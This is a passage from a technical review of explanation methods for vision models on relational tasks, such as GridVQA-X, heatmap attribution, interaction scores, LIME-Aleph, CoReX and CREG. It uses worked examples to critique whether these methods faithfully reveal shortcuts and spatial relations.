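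Cardozo and colleagues therefore trained 100 networks with each shortcut and 100 without it. They used the explanations of 70 networks from each group to train a classifier to predict which group an explanation comes from, and tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 networks. On images of simple shapes, the classifier's accuracy with heatmaps was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the shortcut, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people cannot see. However, the classifier was trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, which someone with one network and an unknown shortcut would not have.

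### The questions and shortcuts in GridVQA-X

When a model relies on a tag or stripe in the image as a shortcut, a heatmap can mark it. A model can also take a shortcut by ignoring a relation, which leaves nothing new to mark. Belsare and colleagues designed GridVQA-X, published in June 2026, to test whether explanations can reveal this second kind of shortcut.

Each image is a grid of coloured shapes, either sparse or dense. Relational questions have one, two or three anchors and identify the objects by shape, by colour or by both, which Belsare and colleagues call "mixed". Most questions come in two forms, counting ("How many red squares are...") and existence ("Is there any red square..."). Some questions have no relation, such as "Is there any red circle?", and others compare two counts. Together, these combinations make 38 groups of questions.

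Belsare and colleagues list four families of shortcut:

- The model ignores the image and gives the most common answer.
- The model matches the words for the target to objects and ignores words such as "left of". This is the "bag-of-words" shortcut.
- The model ignores the question and answers from the most common kind of object in the image.
- The model applies some of the spatial conditions in the question but ignores at least one anchor.

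They generated two datasets, called pure and spurious. The pure set is meant to defeat all four families, while the spurious set is designed to reward the bag-of-words shortcut. The spurious set contains no matching objects outside the region that the question describes, so counting every red square always gives the number of red squares left of the blue circle. On the pure set, the same shortcut gives the right answer only 36 percent of the time.

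As in CLEVR, some counts remain more common than others. For mixed counting questions with three anchors in sparse grids, the most common answer is "1", which is correct 37.2 percent of the time.

### Why ignoring an anchor gives the wrong count

Let Vᵢ be the set of cells that satisfy the condition for anchor i, such as all cells left of the blue circle. The targets must lie in the intersection of all these regions. A model that ignores anchor k searches a larger region, Uₖ, which is the intersection of all the regions except Vₖ. The cells where it can go wrong are

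Cₖ = Uₖ \ Vₖ,

the cells that meet every condition except the one for anchor k. The pure generator puts at least one object that matches the target's description into each Cₖ that has any cells. When it adds further distractors, it also favours these regions.

The valid region Uₖ ∩ Vₖ lies inside Uₖ, so a model that ignores anchor k still counts every true target. It also counts all matching objects in Cₖ, the rest of Uₖ. Since Cₖ contains at least one such object, the model's count is too high.

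Take the question "How many red squares are left of the blue circle and above the green triangle?" and this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | red square | | | | red square |
| Row 2 | | | red square | blue circle | |
| Row 3 | | yellow square | | | |
| Row 4 | | green triangle | | | |
| Row 5 | red square | | | | red square |

Columns 1 to 3 are left of the circle, and rows 1 to 3 are above the triangle. Two red squares lie in both regions, so the answer is two. A model that ignores the circle also counts the red square at the top right and answers three. A model that ignores the triangle counts the red square at the bottom left instead and also answers three. A model that uses the bag-of-words shortcut counts all the red squares and answers five.

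The guarantee fails in two cases. First, Cₖ can be empty. Suppose a question asks for red squares left of the circle and left of the triangle, and the circle is further left. Every cell left of the circle is then also left of the triangle, so no distractor can reveal that a model ignores the triangle. The generator skips such regions. Second, overcounting doesn't change the answer to an existence question if there is at least one true target, so a model that ignores an anchor still correctly answers "yes".

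### The two trained models

Belsare and colleagues trained one MDETR network, a transformer that locates the objects named in a text, on each dataset. Each network first learned to draw boxes around those objects and then to answer the questions. Here, "relational model" means the network trained on the pure set, and "shortcut model" means the one trained on the spurious set.

On the pure set, the relational model scored 100 percent in 37 of the 38 groups and 98 percent in the other, which tested comparisons in dense grids. The shortcut model scored 100 percent on its own set but 49 percent on the pure set. For mixed questions with two anchors, Belsare and colleagues report 8 percent, but this figure is for counting in sparse grids. In dense grids it was 2 percent. All the published percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each group had only about 50 test questions.

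The overall figure of 49 percent combines very different results. Averaged over the groups, the shortcut model answered 96 percent of the questions without a relation correctly, 53 percent of the relational existence questions and 11 percent of the relational counting questions. A model that ignores position would produce this pattern, because it would nearly always answer "yes" to existence questions, which is right about half the time. These accuracies are therefore strong evidence that the shortcut model ignores the relation, but they don't show whether the anchors have any effect inside the network.

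The relational model's near-perfect accuracy is also better evidence against shortcuts than the list of shortcuts, which is incomplete. For example, the list omits searching only the left half of the grid for "left of", a shortcut that would fail whenever the anchor's exact position mattered.

### Results for the heatmap methods

Belsare and colleagues tested three heatmap methods that try to isolate the interaction between text and image, meaning the part of the output that neither contributes alone. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, hide random sets of image patches and words and measure how the model's score v changes. For a patch p, a word t and a set S of other visible parts, the interaction is

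v(S with p and t) − v(S with p) − v(S with t) + v(S).

Suppose the score is 0.1 for S alone, 0.2 with the patch, 0.3 with the word and 0.9 with both. The interaction is then 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. MultiSHAP averages this value over many random sets.

*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to measure how strongly a word affects the output, and then how much each pixel changes that effect. If a model simply adds a score for the text to a score for the image, this change is zero. *DIME* (2022) splits the prediction into what text and image each contribute alone and what their interaction contributes, and produces a separate explanation for each part.

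The ground-truth mask contains the targets and anchors. The table shows each method's mass accuracy, averaged over the question groups, with each model tested on its own dataset.

| Method | Relational model, sparse | Shortcut model, sparse | Relational model, dense | Shortcut model, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

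Belsare and colleagues report overall averages close to the figures for sparse grids. MultiViz averages about 0.44 for both models, while MultiSHAP averages 0.616 for the relational model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. They conclude that MultiViz cannot distinguish the models and that MultiSHAP inherently favours the shortcut model. They also found that DIME's maps were diffuse, with an IoU of around 0.2, and that MultiViz marked scattered fragments, with an IoU of at most about 0.1. MultiSHAP outlined objects much better but also marked distractors that matched the target's description.

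The low IoU scores show that DIME and MultiViz locate objects badly. But the similar mass accuracies don't show that the methods gave the same explanation for both models. The mask contains both targets and anchors, so a map that marks only targets can have the same mass accuracy as one that marks only anchors. MultiViz's averages also hide differences between groups. In sparse grids, it scored 0.38 for the relational model and 0.52 for the shortcut model on existence questions about shape with two anchors, but 0.43 and 0.25 on existence questions without a relation.

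A faithful method might score higher for the shortcut model, as MultiSHAP does. Every matching object in the spurious set is a target, so a faithful map of the shortcut model would mark only those objects and have a mass accuracy of 1. A faithful map of the relational model might also mark distractors that the model had to reject. If that map spread relevance evenly over the five red squares and two anchors in the example grid, its mass accuracy would be 4/7, or 0.57.

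A fairer test would be to explain both models on the same images, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and score targets, anchors and distractors separately. Belsare and colleagues planned to run the shortcut model on the pure set, but they reported detailed scores for each model only on its own set. The anchors would be especially informative. If the blue circle moves from column 4 to column 2, the correct answer changes from two to one, while the bag-of-words answer stays at five. A faithful explanation should give the circle considerable relevance for the relational model and little or none for the shortcut model.

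### The claim that the correct explanation is unique

Belsare and colleagues claim to have proved that the targets and anchors are the only correct explanation. They argue that altering a distractor cannot change the answer, so any relevance assigned to a distractor must be unfaithful.

In the example grid, painting the yellow square red adds a third red square to the valid region and changes the answer from two to three. Moving the red square at the top right into column 2 has the same effect. The claim therefore holds only for changes that leave a distractor a distractor. By that standard, the targets would not matter either, since moving a target to another free cell in the valid region leaves the answer at two.

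A model has to examine distractors to reject them, as with the large green cube in the CLEVR scene. It could even count all five red squares and subtract the three in the wrong places. An explanation that marked the distractors would then be faithful, even though the model's answers would always agree with the rule.

MultiSHAP can also mark distractors because it hides random parts of the image, so the blue circle is missing in some of its trials. If the relational model then counts every red square above the triangle, the one at the top right does affect its answer, but only when the circle is hidden.

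The sign of the relevance also matters. In an example from Wang and Wang, a model saw a photograph of a white dog and a brown dog and correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" The white dog had negative interactions with the question, which they interpret as the model reducing the weight of misleading evidence. GridVQA-X uses absolute values, so it penalises a negative score on a distractor as heavily as a positive one.

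### What interaction scores measure

EMAP and InterSHAP each give a single score, not a heatmap, for the whole interaction between text and image. Belsare and colleagues expected this score to rise with each added anchor for the relational model and to stay the same for the shortcut model. Instead, for the relational model on mixed counting questions, EMAP's score fell from 0.821 with one anchor to 0.673 with three, and InterSHAP's fell from 0.921 to 0.629. EMAP also attributed about 60 percent of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction, which Belsare and colleagues consider a false sign of complex reasoning.

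For EMAP, that last criticism is mistaken. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, define interaction as anything that a model cannot compute by adding a score for the text to a score for the image. EMAP finds the closest sum by running the model on every combination of text and image in a dataset. For each original pair, it takes

average score for this text + average score for this image − average score overall.

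Suppose a model receives the word "red" or "blue" and an image of a red or blue square, and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average score is 0.5 for each word, each image and the whole set, so EMAP gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every pair. EMAP loses all the information about matching, so all of that information counts as interaction.

Hessel and Lee tested EMAP on a similar task, in which a model had to decide whether two vectors, one standing for the text and one for the image, pointed in broadly similar directions. Removing the interaction with EMAP cut a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent. The shortcut model also has to match words to objects, because it cannot count red squares without both the question and the image. A high interaction score for it is therefore correct, even though it ignores "left of". Belsare and colleagues call the shortcut "cross-modal"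 in their abstract but "unimodal" when they check the trained model. MultiViz also treats plain matching as interaction. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the word "birds" highlights all the birds in a photograph.

The assumption that interaction must increase with each anchor is also unproven. *MSCR* (2026), a study of models that combine several kinds of input, describes InterSHAP as the share of a model's output behaviour that comes from interaction, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives an example with tissue images and genetic data. The model's output is 1.05 with both inputs, 0.4 with one alone, 0.6 with the other alone, and 0 with neither. The interaction is ½ × (1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0) = 0.025, or about 2.4 percent of the total. One problem with using shares is that they can fall while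 the interaction itself grows. If interaction rises from 4 to 6 units and everything else from 1 to 3, the share falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

The questions may also lower the share. If a region bounded by three anchors usually contains few targets, the model can partly predict the count from the text, without any interaction with the image. Belsare and colleagues' figures show that "1" is a common answer to such questions.

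"Left of" relates two objects in the same image. The model needs the text to identify which objects to compare, but comparing their positions is an interaction within the image. EMAP and InterSHAP treat the image as a single input, so they cannot separate this comparison from the rest of what the model does with the image. A third anchor adds another comparison of positions, but it need not increase the share of interaction between text and image under either score's definition.

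## Explanations that state the relation or the rule

Some explanation methods score pairs of regions or return a rule such as "a green square is left of a blue square", because a heatmap cannot express a relation. With synthetic data, researchers can compare these outputs with the rule used to generate the images.

### Taylor-CAM and pairs of regions

*Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) extended Grad-CAM from single regions to pairs. Its method, Taylor-CAM, measures how much a change in one region would alter the importance of another. In the paper's example, an automated driver sees a yield sign and a passing car. If an empty road replaces the car, the sign's meaning changes from "stop" to "go".

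The mathematical tool is the second derivative. For an output F and two inputs x and y, ∂²F/∂x∂y measures how the effect of x changes as y changes. It is 1 for F = xy and 0 for F = x + y, where x has the same effect whatever y is. Taylor-CAM applies this to the features of the last convolutional layer. If xᵢₚ is the value of feature p in region i, the score for regions i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σₘ xᵢₚ · ∂²F / (∂xᵢₚ ∂xⱼₘ).

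Lerman and colleagues square this score, because a change in either direction matters, and add the results for (i, j) and (j, i). The method takes a trained network, an image and a question, and returns a ranked list of pairs of boxes.

Taylor-CAM was tested on a Relation Network trained on Sort-of-CLEVR, a simplified, two-dimensional version of CLEVR. Each image contains six objects, each a different colour, and the three questions ask which shape is closest to a given object, which is furthest from it, and how many objects share its shape. For each question, the test used 20 images that the network had answered correctly, annotated with the given object and the objects that determine the answer. Taylor-CAM counted as correct if its top pair of boxes overlapped the annotated pair, and Grad-CAM if its two highest-scoring regions included that pair. GLIDER, like Taylor-CAM, is based on second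 derivatives.

| Question | Taylor-CAM | Grad-CAM | GLIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 90% | 35% | 60% |
| Furthest | 55% | 50% | 35% |
| Same shape (count) | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Taylor-CAM's advantage is large on "closest", but on "furthest" it leads Grad-CAM by only one image out of 20. The method is poorly suited to the counting question because a pair cannot contain all the objects when three or four share a shape.

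Taylor-CAM also does not state the relation, so people have to infer it. Ten people looked at its top four pairs for each image and guessed which of the three questions the network had received. They were right 76 percent of the time for "closest", 55 percent for "furthest" and 48 percent for the count, compared with 33 percent by chance. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 44, 14 and 30 percent. The pairs therefore help people infer the relation.

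Lerman and colleagues point out that the method can miss a relation if changing an object would leave the answer the same. Suppose the furthest shape is a circle and so is the second furthest. Removing the furthest one doesn't change the answer, so the pair may get a low score. The images contain only squares and circles, so this must happen often.

The pair score can also be high when a network compares nothing. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For classifiers, Lerman and colleagues use softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, to obtain nonzero higher derivatives. But softmax itself creates interactions. Suppose a network adds a points for the square and b points for the circle, and converts the sum into the probability 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)). It never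 compares the two objects, yet the second derivative with respect to a and b is about −0.09 at a + b = 1.

### LIME-Aleph and learned rules

LIME-Aleph returns a logical rule. It needs one image and a classifier that outputs a probability, but no access to the classifier's weights. Rabold and colleagues tested it on their grid images of coloured squares, where it works as follows:

1. Segment the image. Here the segments are the 64 cells of the grid.
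2. Perturb the image. LIME hides random sets of cells and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs.
3. Select the k cells with the largest weights.
4. Name the colour of each selected cell and list the relations between the cells. The vocabulary has six relations: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under.
5. For each relation, swap the two cells in the image, update the list of relations and run the classifier again. If its output is at least 0.8, the new image becomes a positive example, otherwise a negative one.
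6. Pass the examples to Aleph, a program for inductive logic programming, which means learning logical rules from examples. Aleph takes a positive example, writes the most specific rule that fits it, and then drops conditions so that the rule covers more positives while avoiding negatives.

For an image with a green square left of a blue one, and k = 3, Aleph learned exactly the generator's rule: an image belongs to the concept if it has a green part to the left of a blue part.

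The tower was harder. The table shows the true rule beside the two that Aleph learned, and how many of the six possible stacking orders each rule accepts.

| Source | Rule | Orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Blue is at the bottom, with green and cyan stacked directly on it in either order | 2 |
| LIME-Aleph, k = 3 | Cyan is directly on another square | 4 |
| LIME-Aleph, k = 4 | Cyan is somewhere above blue | 3 |

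Both learned rules are too general, and the rule for k = 3 misclassified two of the eleven examples Aleph learned it from. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, suggests reading the two rules together, since one rules out cyan at the bottom and the other "basically gives the color of the foundation". But both rules accept a stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top, which is not a tower.

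### The true rule, the outputs and the computation

The rule "green left of blue" is correct in the sense that it matches the generator's rule. But people might expect an explanation to match any of three things:

- The true rule. The stated rule gives the right label for every image that the generator can produce.
- The model's outputs. The stated rule gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers usually measure this as fidelity, the share of images on which the rule and the network agree.
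- The model's computation. The network reaches its answer by checking the conditions in the stated rule.

The true rule agrees with a network on exactly the images that the network classifies correctly. The "left of" network classified 93.47 percent of its validation images correctly, so the true rule, which LIME-Aleph found, has a fidelity of 93.47 percent on them. A rule with higher fidelity would have to reproduce some of the network's mistakes, so it could not be the true rule.

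A perfect match on the tested images can still be misleading. Suppose LIME-Aleph selects a green square in column 2, a blue square in column 5 and a background cell in column 7, all in the same row. Three cells form three pairs, so swapping can produce only three new images. The table compares two rules on these images and on one that LIME-Aleph would not generate.

| Image | Green's column | Blue's column | Green is left of blue | Green is in the left half |
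|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Green and blue swapped | 5 | 2 | no | no |
| Green and background swapped | 7 | 5 | no | no |
| Blue and background swapped | 2 | 7 | yes | yes |
| Not generated | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

The rules "green left of blue" and "green in the left half" agree on all four images that Aleph would learn from. If the network classified images only by whether the green square was in the left half, Aleph would receive the same examples and could still return "green left of blue". It could not return the shortcut as a rule, because its vocabulary has no term for absolute position. Rabold and colleagues' own rule for "left of" rests on three positive and four negative examples. These contain at most four different images, because swapping a pair gives the same picture whichever relation prompted the swap.

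Testing more images would expose this shortcut, but when two rules always agree, no number of images can show which one the network computes. In Lerman and colleagues' toy driving task, cars are rectangles, signs are triangles, and the correct answer is "stop" when the image contains a car and the yield sign, a red triangle. Taylor-CAM sometimes paired the sign with a car, as expected, but in other cases it paired one car with all the other cars. Lerman and colleagues concluded that the network was checking that there was a car and that no car was red. Every object has a different colour, so this was enough to infer that the red object was the sign. The evidence for this strategy is the pair scores themselves, but the example shows how a network could always answer correctly without computing the rule as stated.

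The three targets coincide if the classifier is the rule itself. Rabold describes an early test of this kind, with generated drawings of graves and no neural network. A grave counted as "iron age" if it had at least two of three attributes: a narrow shape, a northward orientation and thick corner stones. To explain the classification of one grave, Aleph learned the rule "iron age if oriented north" from ten iron age graves and ten Viking ones. This rule is wrong for two of the eight combinations of attributes. For another grave, Aleph learned "oriented north, or narrow with thick corner stones", which is wrong for one combination. The classifier could have no hidden shortcut. The explanations were wrong because twenty examples were too few to determine the rule.

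### CoReX and the Picasso faces

The features that a large network learns lack the obvious boundaries and colour names of squares in a grid. The Picasso dataset is closer to natural photographs than such grids are. To make it, Rabold and co-workers started with frontal photographs of faces, painted over the eyes, nose and mouth with patches of skin, and pasted features from a common pool into the same four places. The features are in their natural positions in the positive images and mixed up in the negative ones. Every image has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, so listing the parts does not distinguish positive images from negative ones.

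However, a network can solve Picasso without comparing any parts. Two interchangeable eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in twelve ways. If the nose and the mouth are each in their usual place, the eyes must be too. A network could therefore solve the task by checking one fixed region of the picture for a nose and another for a mouth.

Before CoReX, Rabold and co-workers tried a simpler method on Picasso. They trained small detectors to locate eyes, noses and mouths from a network's internal features, took the 50 positive and 50 negative images the network was least certain about, and gave Aleph the relations between the detected parts. For two of the three networks, the resulting rule was that an image is a face if the nose is above the mouth and some other part is above the nose. Fidelity ranged from 99.05 to 99.75 percent across the three networks. The rule does not include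 eyes, and it matches the true rule only because eyes are the only other parts in a Picasso image that could be above the nose.

Researchers chose the concepts for that method in advance, and a detector can find a nose even when the network doesn't use it. CoReX instead selects concepts by their relevance to the network's answer. It treats each filter (a learned feature detector) in the last convolutional layer as one concept. An extension of LRP computes how much each filter contributed to the answer and where in the image. CoReX keeps the filters above a relevance threshold, outlines their regions, and records relations such as "above", "overlaps" or "close to". Aleph then learns rules from these records, using the network's answers as labels. The output is a set of rules with a heatmap for each concept.

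Finzel and colleagues applied CoReX to the VGG16 network, using 500 Picasso images from its training set and 500 from its test set, and learned a separate set of rules for each. The rules matched the network's output on 98.6 percent of the training images and 99.8 percent of the test images.

These figures are less informative than they seem, partly because Aleph learned from the same images on which Finzel and colleagues measured the agreement. The network was also nearly always right, so anyone who knew how the dataset was made could have reached this level of fidelity without examining the network. The network made seven mistakes on the 500 training images, all of them mixed-up faces that it accepted, and none on the test images. The true rule therefore agrees with the network on 493 of the 500 training images, or 98.6 percent, exactly as CoReX's rules did, and on all of the test images.

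The rule that covers the most test images is "face, if concept 282 is above concept 396", and it covers only 62 of the 250 faces. The next two cover 52 and 40. None of the rules looks like "eyes above nose above mouth", and a person has to look at example images to work out what concept 282 is. The result also depends on the program that learns the rules. When Finzel and colleagues replaced Aleph with a newer program, Popper, fidelity on the test images was 89.0 percent with one setting and 84.6 percent with another. The rules used 9 concepts in one case and 296 in the other, although the network was the same.

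Finzel and colleagues also tested the network's computation more directly by switching off filters. When they switched off the 162 filters whose relevance on the test images was below the threshold, the network's F1 score was 0.992. When they also switched off the 31 filters that appear in the rules, it fell to 0.669, about what a network would score by always answering "face" if half of the images are faces. The network evidently needs at least some of these 31 filters, but Finzel and colleagues did not compare the result with switching off 31 other highly relevant filters. Switching off a filter also removes a feature altogether, so the test cannot show whether the network uses the feature's position relative to another.

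Rules can match a network's outputs closely without describing how it computes them, as their network for teapots and vases shows. The rules for "teapot" agreed with the network on 99.7 percent of the images. Yet the network still scored a perfect F1 after the researchers switched off all ten filters in those rules, so it could classify the images without any of the concepts the explanation named.

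The human evaluation of CoReX used photographs of birds rather than Picasso faces. Four bird experts ranked four kinds of explanation by usefulness: heatmaps, sentences, CoReX's combination of the two, and official descriptions of the species. They preferred the combination and the official descriptions to heatmaps or sentences alone. Their rankings agreed moderately for sparrows (0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all for blackbirds (0.18). The experts favored the official descriptions even though these contain no information about the network, so a study like this can show that an explanation is plausible and useful but not that it is faithful.

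### Learning rules from Kandinsky images

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, a system that learns a rule separating classes of labelled Kandinsky images, rather than explaining an existing classifier. It cuts out the objects, converts each into a list of numbers with a pretrained image encoder, groups similar objects into clusters, and learns which clusters or pairs of clusters indicate a positive image. At this stage the rule contains only placeholders, such as "positive if p(V, R)", where V and R are clusters. A language model then uses pictures from the clusters to put the placeholder into words.

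Gao and colleagues used three patterns. "Two-pair" is the pattern from Müller and Holzinger's worked example, in which the objects in each of two pairs share a shape, but only one pair also shares a colour. "One-red" requires at least one red object, and "one-triangle" at least one triangle. Each pattern had 30 images for learning and 30 for testing, half of them positive. The table gives the best accuracy in ten runs for γILP with its stronger encoder, an ordinary vision transformer, and three language models from 2025, which were given a few labelled examples.

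| Pattern | γILP | Vision transformer | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pair | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| One-red | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| One-triangle | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Of the three patterns, only two-pair is relational, since a single object is enough to make an image positive in the other two. It is also the only pattern on which no system scored close to perfect.

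Gao and colleagues judged each learned rule by its precision (the share of the cases it accepts that are positive) and its recall (the share of positive cases it accepts). The rules for one-red and one-triangle were perfect on both. The final rule for two-pair was that an image is positive if two objects have the same shape but different colours. Every two-pair image satisfies this, so the rule's recall is 1. But the rule omits the pair that must match in colour, so it would also accept an image of a red triangle, a blue triangle, a red circle and a yellow circle, which is not a two-pair image. If this rule produced the score of 0.75, it accepted half of the negative test images. In other runs, γILP found rules that were too specific, including one that produced no false positives but fitted only one combination of shapes and colours.

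Putting the explanation into words can make it broader than the clusters it describes. For two-pair, the language models described one placeholder as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and another as the same relation between circles. Gao and colleagues' procedure then merged the two into a rule about any shape. The published rule therefore covers squares, although neither of these clusters contained any. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave equivalent descriptions of the clusters, so the naming seems reliable for patterns this simple.

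Language models did worse when they had to find a rule themselves. In a related test, Gao and colleagues gave them pictures of handwritten digits and a list of facts, such as which picture shows the successor of the digit in another. The names of the relations were replaced with random strings. The models had to state a rule for a target such as "even" or "odd". GPT-5 found complete rules for all six targets, o3 for four and Gemini 2.5 Pro for two.

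Gemini's incorrect rule for "even" was that a digit is even if its successor also has a successor, which is true of both 0 and 1. For "odd", o3 incorrectly gave a list of the five pictures that the prompt had already labelled odd, which fits every example but can't be used to classify a new picture. When Gao and colleagues restored the names of the relations, o3 correctly stated that the successor of zero is odd, and so is the number two after any odd number. It may have recalled this definition from the word "odd" rather than inferred it from the examples.

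### FLUENT and rules without arrangement

FLUENT also explains an image with a logical rule, but its rules concern which concepts are present or absent. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, illustrate it with the green metallic sweat bee, which has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but lacks a fuzzy body and dense hair on those legs.

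Experts write the rules in advance, and FLUENT selects one of them. Its inputs are the classifier's label for the image, the outputs of separate predictors for each concept, and measured error rates for both. Suppose a rule requires concept A and the absence of concept B, and the predictors' outputs match it. If A's predictor detects A in 90 percent of the images that contain it, B's predictor correctly reports B's absence in 80 percent of the images without it, and each concept occurs in half of all images, the concepts contribute (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18. FLUENT multiplies this by the probability that an image of the rule's class receives the label the classifier gave. If that is 0.7, the rule scores 0.126. FLUENT presents the rule with the highest score as the explanation, along with highlighted examples of its concepts.

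The synthetic test has three classes, 16 concepts and six rules. The generator's record determines which rule each of the 300 test images satisfies, and FLUENT is correct if it picks that rule. With the best of the 12 pretrained networks that Mirhaji and colleagues tried, FLUENT picked the right rule in 96.7 percent of cases.

With a weaker network, FLUENT's rules described the images fairly well but often failed to explain the classifier's answers. A classifier based on ResNet-50 labelled only 39.0 percent of the images correctly, little better than guessing among three classes. FLUENT still picked the right rule for 69.7 percent of them, and the class belonging to the chosen rule was right for 85.3 percent. The chosen rule's class must therefore have differed from the classifier's answer for at least 46.3 percent of the images. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not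 reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning.

Good classification does not guarantee a correct rule. Two versions of the ConvNeXt V2-L network each labelled more than 94 percent of the images correctly, but FLUENT chose the right rule for 93.7 percent of the images with one version and only 54.0 percent with the other. For that second version, the concept predictors were right 56.9 percent of the time.

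FLUENT's dataset tests how concepts are combined, but it doesn't test relations. A natural Picasso face and a mixed-up one both contain two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a rule about the presence of these parts gives the same result for both. An expert could add "the nose is above the mouth" as a separate concept, but the concept predictor would then have to detect the relation, and the rule would show only that the predictor had found it.

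## Tracing position and number inside transformers

Most current vision-language models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers use attention to pass information between the tokens. Attention by itself treats the tokens as an unordered set. If a red square and a blue circle each filled one patch, swapping them would leave the set unchanged, and the model could not determine which shape was on the left. Designers therefore give every token a position code. Some models add the code, a second list of numbers, to the patch's own numbers at the start. Models with rotary codes instead rotate the lists that attention compares, in every layer, by an angle that depends on the token's position.

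A heatmap method that ignores these position codes can miss evidence about position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore them. Suppose one number in a token is 4, with 3 from the patch and 1 from the code, and it receives 8 units of relevance as LRP works back from the output. LRP divides these in proportion, 6 to the patch and 2 to the code. The earlier versions leave the code's 2 units out of the heatmap, while their new variant adds them to that patch's relevance. In three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer that classifies photographs, the codes received 17, 22 and 9 percent of all relevance.

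Bakish and colleagues also construct a toy transformer whose output depends only on the positions of its two inputs. Ordinary LRP gives both inputs zero relevance. That is correct for their content, which cannot affect the output, but the relevance map has no entries for their positions.

On ImageNet photographs, the new variant's heatmaps overlapped better with the outlines of objects (mean IoU rose from 50.1 to 51.4 percent for the largest DeiT and from 52.9 to 55.9 percent for the smallest). When Bakish and colleagues deleted the least relevant pixels first, the networks' accuracy also fell less with the new variant. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, the older method did better in three of six comparisons. None of these tests involves a relation. The final heatmap still gives one score per patch, so it can show that the position of the red square mattered but not that the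 square had to be on the left.

### Reading relations from attention

Researchers can also look for relations in a model's attention. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a course project by four students at ETH Zurich, did this with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Half of the relations in the project's generated images are shown by an arrow joining two shapes, and the other half only by the shapes' positions. The model correctly answered 92.1 percent of questions about where a given arrow points, but only 61.8 percent of those about the relative position of two shapes.

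The students then trained a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that tries to predict the correct answer from the layer's attention. The probes did little better than chance at predicting an arrow's direction in every layer, although the model was nearly always right. They did fairly well at predicting which shapes an arrow connects, although the model answered only 51.2 percent of those questions correctly. Whether a probe finds a relation in attention is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has that relation or uses it. The probes may also have missed information because the students averaged the attention over each layer's 32 heads, which compute attention separately.

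To test whether the model relied on the image, the students rendered each scene again without one shape or one relation. Accuracy on arrow direction fell to 76.4 percent, while accuracy on position rose slightly, to 64.5 percent. They conclude that the model answers position questions from statistical regularities rather than from the image. The evidence doesn't support this, because removing a relation that has no arrow changes no pixels, and removing a shape that the question doesn't mention leaves the other two where they were. Swapping the two shapes in the question would have been a better test.

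### CREG's compass

Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, start from an ordinary heatmap and measure whether its relevance lies in the direction of the relation. Suppose the question is where the red square is relative to the blue circle, and the square is 60 pixels to the left. CREG works as follows:

1. Take the centre of the anchor, here the blue circle, as the origin.
2. Find the direction and distance ρ from the origin to each patch.
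3. Multiply the patch's relevance by exp(−ρ²/2σ²), so that distant patches count for less. The width σ is 1.2 times the distance between anchor and target, here 72 pixels.
4. Divide the directions into eight sectors of 45 degrees, add up the weighted relevance in each, and divide by the total.
5. Take the sector with the largest share and measure the angle between its centre and the true direction from anchor to target. This angle is the direction alignment error.

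If the heatmap has only three patches with any relevance, and one sector is centred on "left", the calculation looks like this:

| Patch | Direction | Distance | Relevance | Weight | Weighted relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the red square | left | 60 | 5 | 0.71 | 3.53 |
| On the bare background | up | 40 | 2 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| On a green triangle | right | 120 | 6 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The triangle has the highest relevance in the heatmap, but the left sector has 52 percent of the weighted total, so the error is 0 degrees. A random heatmap has an average error of about 90 degrees.

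Tan and colleagues applied CREG to three sets of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. The best heatmap method on each set had a mean error between 47 and 61 degrees. A control that used no model and spread relevance evenly over the target's box had an error between 14 and 33 degrees.

The success of that control shows that CREG shares a weakness with mask scores. Tan and colleagues also generated artificial heatmaps for 500 random arrangements of two objects. Maps that marked only the target had an error of 11.5 degrees, compared with 12.3 degrees for maps that marked the target and anchor equally. CREG takes the anchor's position from its box, so a heatmap can score well without any sign that the model used the anchor.

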